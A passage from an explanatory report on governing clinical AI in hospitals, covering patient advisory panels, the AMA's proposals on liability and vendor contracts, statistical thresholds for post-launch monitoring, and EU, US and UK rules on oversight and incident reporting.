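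*Perspective on patient and non-academic partner engagement*, a December 2025 article on health chatbots, makes the harsher criticism that the people most in need, such as those who are very ill or under intense pressure as caregivers, are often the least able to take part. Former caregivers like Gries can partly fill this gap because they remember the pressure, but they can't stand in for people who distrust hospitals too much to volunteer.

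Surveys reach more people. UC Davis Health, the site of the scribe study described earlier, emailed more than 9,000 patients before introducing a scribe and used the results to decide how to present it. Becker's Hospital Review's *UC Davis uses patient feedback to guide AI scribe rollout* reports that about 1,900 replied and nearly half of them expected the tool to improve care. Only about a fifth of patients replied, so those who expected an improvement were about a tenth of the people invited. The patients who didn't reply may have been indifferent, busy or opposed.

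A panel is better than a survey at finding concerns, but worse at measuring how common they are. A hospital could use a few focus groups to write the survey questions, then check which groups of patients seldom reply. It would still have to approach some of those patients directly, for example through interpreters or community clinics.

### Influence without a vote

Consulting patients is tokenism if the hospital has already decided what to do. According to the same December 2025 article, power usually lies with researchers and technologists unless the patients have considerable privilege themselves, and patients often lack the resources to take part meaningfully. Stanford addresses some of this by paying and training its panel and letting members revise the draft report. Two representatives also helped write the editorial about the programme. But the panel only advises the committee that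 makes the final decision.

Other organisations give patients different amounts of power. At Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, a board of patients and community members advises leaders on AI and has written its own framework for assessing projects, according to *Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence*. In Britain, patients sit on the committee that oversees proposals at the AI Centre for Value Based Healthcare, a consortium that develops and introduces healthcare AI. Two of those patients and the centre's ethics lead wrote in a guest article for Understanding Patient Data that the committee had reviewed proposals for four years.

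Giving the panel's ten unelected members a veto would be hard to defend, particularly over a tool that could save the lives of patients they have never met. Seats on the deciding committee seem a better compromise. Even without giving them seats, the committee could reply briefly in writing to each of the panel's recommendations, with reasons for any it rejects. Panel members and outsiders could then see whether the panel's work had made a difference.

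### Technical quality and speed

Patients can't judge a model's calibration by discussing it on a video call. Finding that the hip-fracture detector's threshold was badly wrong for Stanford's images required X-rays with known answers. HEAL-AI doesn't ask the panel for that kind of judgement. Its small team has limited technical expertise and relies on the hospital's data scientists. Other parts of the FURM assessment cover usefulness and fairness.

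The panel depends on the plain-English explanation it is given. If that explanation states a tool's accuracy but omits that nobody has tested the tool on the hospital's own patients, members may discuss privacy and never learn about the larger risk. Someone independent of the proposing team should check the explanation, which should also give results as counts, such as how many of 100 patients with a fracture the tool would miss, so that members can judge whether that is acceptable without training in statistics.

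Yesil objects that gathering detailed feedback from patients is too slow to keep up with software updates. Mello and colleagues report that involving patients didn't delay Stanford's assessments, which is believable given the 30-day target and groups of four. Repeating the process for every update would be excessive. A faster model that produces the same kind of note needs new technical tests, but patients should be consulted again if the scribe starts to suggest diagnoses or the company wants to keep recordings longer.

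### Using generative AI in place of patients

A hospital short of time might ask a chatbot to answer as if it were a 70-year-old with kidney failure. *Do Androids Dream of Lived Experience?* (Lammons and Cezair-Phillip, September 2026) discusses the risks, uncertainties and good practice of using generative AI in patient and public involvement.

A simulated patient would probably list familiar worries such as privacy, errors and less time with the doctor. It has never been a patient at the hospital, so it can't report that the night staff on one ward turn on every light to take blood. Its answers could also repeat stereotypes about older or disabled people in a confident first-person voice. The Rwandan study provides some indirect evidence for concern, since its AI graders missed demographic bias that local clinicians saw. They were scoring text, not playing patients, but a model that misses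 local bias in one task may miss it in the other.

Generative AI could still help real patients take part, for instance by drafting the plain-English explanation of a tool or translating it for people who don't speak English. Someone would have to check those drafts for omissions, as with other AI-written text. A hospital that wanted to use simulated patients could first have them review several tools that a real panel also reviewed, then count the concerns that only the real patients raised.

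## Who keeps checking after launch, and who answers for harm

Stanford's patient panel does most of its work before a tool goes live, but some faults appear only later, when the patients, the software or the staff's habits change. Someone then has to notice the fault and stop the tool, and someone has to compensate any patients harmed. On 29 October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' group in the United States, published a brief on who should do what. Muoio (2026) reports in *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* that the brief builds on the AMA's earlier guidance for organisations that use clinical AI.

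### How the AMA divides responsibility

*AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the brief gives separate duties to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI tools. The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't be expected to act as the safeguard against patient harm from AI when they have little control over how the tools are built and introduced.

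Two weeks later the AMA called for federal and state laws along the same lines. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describes what it wants for each party:

- Physicians would be protected from liability if they used a tool as intended and it still injured a patient.
- AI companies would have to carry enough liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.
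- Hospitals, insurers and technology vendors would be responsible for harmful errors that result from requiring the use of a particular product.

The AMA also expects organisations to govern the tools they deploy. In a toolkit summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *AMA issues AI guidance for health systems*, it asks them to list permitted and prohibited uses, train staff and set up oversight. Since 2019, AMA policy has been that liability should create an incentive to reduce a risk for the party best placed to know about it and reduce it.

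That principle is sensible, but applying it requires knowing what went wrong. One of the AMA's examples is an AI that recommends a plausible treatment on the basis of incomplete laboratory results. Depending on the details, any of the three parties could have prevented the harm:

| What the records show | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The missing result never reached the software | The hospital, which runs the data connection |
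| The result reached the software, but the model ignored it | The developer |
| The screen warned that a result was missing, and the doctor ordered the treatment anyway | The doctor |

If nobody kept those records, the clearest evidence left may be the doctor's signature on the order.

The phrase "as intended" could also remove most of the proposed protection's value. A scribe's intended use usually includes a doctor reading every draft. A doctor who signs a draft containing an error has arguably not used the scribe as intended, so the protection might not apply in the cases that worry doctors most. Experiments with planted errors suggest that careful doctors will miss many of them, and lawmakers would have to specify whether missing one counts as misuse.

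Doctors can also face a claim for ignoring AI. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) notes that the standard of care, the level of skill the law expects of a reasonable doctor, may come to include using AI. An earlier AMA brief on state law also treats liability for not using AI as an open issue. A doctor might then be at fault either for following a wrong alert or for overriding a correct one.

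Patients are at risk if the law protects doctors before it makes anyone else answerable for harm. Patients' lawyers know how to bring a malpractice claim against a doctor. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts increasingly hold companies responsible for what their AI systems do, but he also cited the difficulty of proving fault in an opaque model. Protecting doctors seems fair only if the same law gives patients a workable claim against the developer or the hospital. The insurance requirement makes it more likely that the company can pay.

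### Contracts that pass the risk to the user

In an indemnification clause, one party to a contract promises to cover the other's losses. If a hospital agrees to indemnify a vendor and a patient sues the vendor, the hospital pays. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the AMA's framework targets such clauses in vendors' contracts.

A contract can protect a vendor even without an indemnity. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable, because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Leaving those decisions to doctors is supposed to protect patients, but in this case it protected the developer.

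The KevinMD opinion article *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026) argues that terms putting all the risk of a model's mistakes on clinicians are also bad business, because careful clinicians will eventually read them and stop trusting the company. It recommends that vendors make clear claims about performance, define the intended use and offer a real indemnity. It says disclaiming everything no longer works when the software writes a suicide risk assessment.

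Hospitals may have more bargaining power than they use. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, training material from an American provider of malpractice insurance for nurses, calls the present a buyer's market. It advises buyers to ask for an indemnity, adequate insurance, information that helps them monitor the tool, and agreement that the standard disclaimers won't apply. It also suggests judging each tool by how likely it is to be wrong, whether anyone could catch the error, how badly a patient could be hurt, and how easily an injured patient could win a claim. A large hospital group can probably negotiate all of these contract terms, but a doctor in a small practice who clicks "accept" on a subscription can't, which is a good reason to set some of them in law.

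### What developers and hospitals say

Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how their systems perform, arguing that many are "black boxes" whose flaws staff can't easily find. AdvaMed, which represents American device makers, wants the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to keep its current approach to devices that use generative AI and to avoid monitoring rules that add work regardless of a product's risk. This is a fair objection to a uniform rule, because software that writes appointment reminders doesn't need the same checks as an insulin calculator.

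Developers can also reasonably argue that hospitals control much of what happens. For example, each hospital sets the threshold for Epic's sepsis alert and decides who receives it. Ngwu (2026), in *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, mostly agrees with developers on this point. Vendors can supply documents and updates, but Ngwu holds the hospital responsible for approving and overseeing the tool locally, and for keeping its own record of which version is running.

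Developers need a hospital's confirmed outcomes to find local faults, as they did with the hip-fracture detector at Stanford. A hospital can see that results have got worse but may be unable to find out what changed inside the model. Contracts that require the hospital to share confirmed outcomes and the vendor to disclose every update would address both problems.

### Twelve deployments with no reported oversight

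Hospitals may be doing little to check AI systems after launch. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. In response, the reviewers proposed a six-point checklist for governing a system from design through maintenance.

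Yesil overstates the finding by concluding that oversight vanishes once the software goes live. Researchers often write up a project around the time of its launch, when there is little later oversight to describe, and journals seldom require them to describe it. A hospital could hold a monthly review meeting that no paper mentions. Examples of oversight after launch include Penda's monitoring of AI Consult and the nurses' complaints that led Michigan to pause its sepsis alert.

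The sample is also small. Even if the 12 studies were a random sample of all published deployments, finding none with formal oversight would be compatible with a true share of up to about 22%. Yesil doesn't say how the reviewers searched for studies or which ones they excluded, so it is unclear how typical the 12 are. The finding is still worrying, because a hospital that wants to copy a good system of oversight will find few published descriptions of one.

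Some doctors want to make such reviews routine. A resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) in April proposed regular physician-led review of patients whose care had involved AI.

### A working monitoring loop

Monitoring starts with a log in which the hospital records, for each output, the time, the model version, the input, the output itself and what the clinician did next. With a language model, the hospital also needs to record the prompt, since rewording it can change the advice as much as replacing the model can. The log contains sensitive patient data, so the hospital has to restrict access and decide how long to keep it.

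Clinicians and engineers review a random sample of the outputs together, perhaps every month, to see how common errors are. They can also review all known high-risk cases, but they should count those separately, because including them would make the error rate look higher than it is.

The override rate, which is how often clinicians reject the AI's output, is easy to measure but hard to interpret. A high rate could mean that the alerts are wrong or that staff are ignoring good ones, as Penda's clinical officers often did. A rate near zero could mean that the system is excellent or that nobody is checking it. Changes in the rate are more useful than its level, so if one ward's rate doubles in a month, somebody should read the overridden cases.

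Results by patient group take longer to build up because each group is smaller. The hospital can decide in advance which groups to follow and how many patients it needs before drawing a conclusion.

When a patient is harmed or nearly harmed, staff can use the log to find others at risk. If a tool accepted a daily prescription for a weekly medicine, engineers can search for every other prescription with the same pattern, and a pharmacist can phone the people affected. This may protect more patients than investigating the original case.

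Updates need a retest in which the old and new versions process the same stored cases. If the new version corrects 20 errors in 500 cases and makes 10 new ones, it is more accurate overall, but a clinician should read the 10 newly wrong cases before anyone switches it on. Ngwu would also reassess a tool after changes outside the model, such as new scanners, a different data feed or a different kind of patient.

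Last, the person with authority over the tool decides what to do. Ngwu lists recalibration, a new threshold, a redesigned workflow, restricted use, suspension and withdrawal. Staff also need to know what replaces the tool while it is off, because turning off a useful warning could harm the patients it would have identified.

### Telling drift from chance

Ngwu's main example is a tool that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) for signs that the heart is pumping weakly. Patients it flags may need an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, to confirm or rule out the problem. Ngwu recommends setting criteria in advance for restricting or suspending the tool, but leaves each hospital to choose the numerical thresholds.

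Here is how a hospital could set them, using invented figures. During testing, 20% of flagged patients turned out to have a weak heart. The hospital now scans 100 flagged patients a month, so it expects about 20 confirmed cases. The number will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 4. Even if nothing had changed, about 8% of months would have 14 or fewer confirmed cases, so one such month doesn't show that the tool is failing.

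The hospital chooses two limits. It will investigate at 12 confirmed cases or fewer, and pause the tool at 10 or fewer:

| Confirmed cases among 100 | Chance if the true rate is still 20% | Chance if it has fallen to 10% | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 or more | 97.5% | 20% | Continue |
| 11 or 12 | 2.0% | 22% | Investigate |
| 10 or fewer | 0.6% | 58% | Pause |

In about one month out of 175, the pause rule would stop a tool that was working normally. If the true rate had halved, the rule would stop the tool in the first month 58% of the time and within three months 93% of the time. Pausing at 12 would catch the problem sooner, but it would give a 26% chance of at least one needless pause in a year. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how much harm a pause does, which is a clinical judgement.

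A monthly limit can miss slow drift. If the rate fell only to 16%, the tool would reach the pause limit in about 6% of months. Adding up the results over a year would reveal the decline. The hospital would expect 240 confirmed cases among 1,200 patients but find about 192, a shortfall that chance alone would produce less than once in a thousand years of monitoring.

Small numbers cause the opposite problem. A clinic with 10 flagged patients a month has an 11% chance of no confirmed cases even when the tool is working normally, so it would need to collect results for ten months to apply the same limits. A small patient group within a large hospital has the same problem. A developer that supplies 50 such clinics could have 500 results in a month if they all shared their data. But the average across clinics might hide a fault at one of them, which is another reason for both parties to monitor.

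When a measure crosses its limit, something has probably changed, but the model may not be the cause. For example, the tool might flag 80% of people with a weak heart and 10% of those without. If 3% of the people tested have the condition, about 20% of the flags will be correct. If the hospital starts testing healthier people and only 1.5% have it, about 11% will be correct, even though the model works as before. Engineers can check whether the scores or the data feed have changed, and clinicians may know that the hospital has opened a screening clinic.

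The confirmed rate also doesn't measure how many patients the tool misses, and it might even rise if the tool stopped flagging difficult cases. The hospital should therefore track how many people the tool flags per 1,000 ECGs and scan a random sample of those it doesn't flag. Some events, such as a single death that reviewers link to the tool's output, should be enough for the hospital to pause the tool and investigate without waiting for statistics.

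### What the law requires of clinicians and organisations

The EU has the most detailed rules on human oversight, but the main ones don't yet apply to medical devices. The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to design them for human oversight and to make the people overseeing them aware of automation bias. Hospitals will have to assign oversight to staff with the training and authority to do it, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and suspend a system that appears to put patients at risk. The Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the date these rules would start to apply to AI in medical devices, but the EU has moved to postpone it to August 2028.

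Since 26 May 2021, the EU's Medical Device Regulation has required manufacturers to collect and analyse data on their products for as long as the products are in use. Data protection law has also restricted significant decisions made entirely by machine since 25 May 2018, but the restriction doesn't apply when a clinician is genuinely involved in the decision.

No general federal law in the United States requires a clinician to oversee clinical AI, so the duty depends on state law and malpractice law. Since 1 September 2025, for instance, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates and to tell patients that they use AI. The FDA requires device manufacturers to investigate complaints, but it doesn't require all of them to keep measuring their AI's accuracy. Since December 2022, the FDA has been able to approve a manufacturer's plan for future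 updates, so that changes within the plan need no new application.

Since 16 June 2025, Great Britain has required manufacturers to follow a surveillance plan for each device. It has no equivalent of the AI Act's oversight duties, so much of the oversight depends on NHS safety standards and professional rules. England's older duty of candour is unusually patient centred. Since November 2014, it has required NHS bodies to tell patients when a safety incident has caused them significant harm, and to apologise, whether or not software was involved.

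### Reporting incidents

The reporting duties for medical devices fall mainly on manufacturers:

| Where | Who must report | Deadline after learning of a serious incident | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Manufacturers | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed | 1996 |
| United States | Hospitals and similar facilities | 10 working days | 1996 |
| EU | Manufacturers | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for a serious public health threat | May 2021 |
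| Great Britain | Manufacturers | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for a serious public health threat | June 2025 |

When a medical device may have contributed to a death, American hospitals must report it to the FDA and the manufacturer. They must report serious injuries of this kind to the manufacturer. Doctors' offices have no such duty, although many of them use AI.

These rules work best when a device visibly breaks. If software misses a fracture and the doctor does too, the hospital is likely to record a missed diagnosis, and nobody may think to report the software. A hospital can reduce this problem by asking on its ordinary incident form whether an AI tool produced anything that staff saw or relied on. Staff may not know which of their systems use AI, so someone with access to the log can check the answer.

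### What falls outside medical device law

The device rules don't apply to software that isn't legally a device. According to *Liability risks of ambient clinical workflows with artificial intelligence* (Gerke et al., 2025), AI note-taking tools in their current form are not regulated devices in the United States, so responsibility for their safety falls to parties other than the FDA. Britain's regulator takes the same view of tools that only transcribe or summarise. A wrong dose in an AI-written note can still hurt a patient as badly as one from a regulated calculator.

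The United States also exempts some clinical decision support from FDA regulation. Under a December 2016 law, software that advises health professionals can qualify if, among other conditions, they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption is based on the assumption that clinicians will do this review, which is weak given the evidence on busy doctors checking AI drafts.

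Other American agencies fill only part of the gap. The Minnesota Medical Association's AI task force (2026) says no national policy covers AI that isn't a medical device. The Federal Trade Commission and the health department's civil rights office have some powers, but the task force considers those powers inadequate. The FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework, but such a framework would not by itself cover software that isn't a device.

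The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product, whether or not it is a medical device. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that an update introduces. It can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person, so the kind of exclusion that the AMA objects to can't block a patient's claim. The patient still has to prove harm and a defect, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive doesn't cover a doctor's own negligence, so a patient hurt by a faulty draft that a doctor approved might need to bring two claims under different rules.
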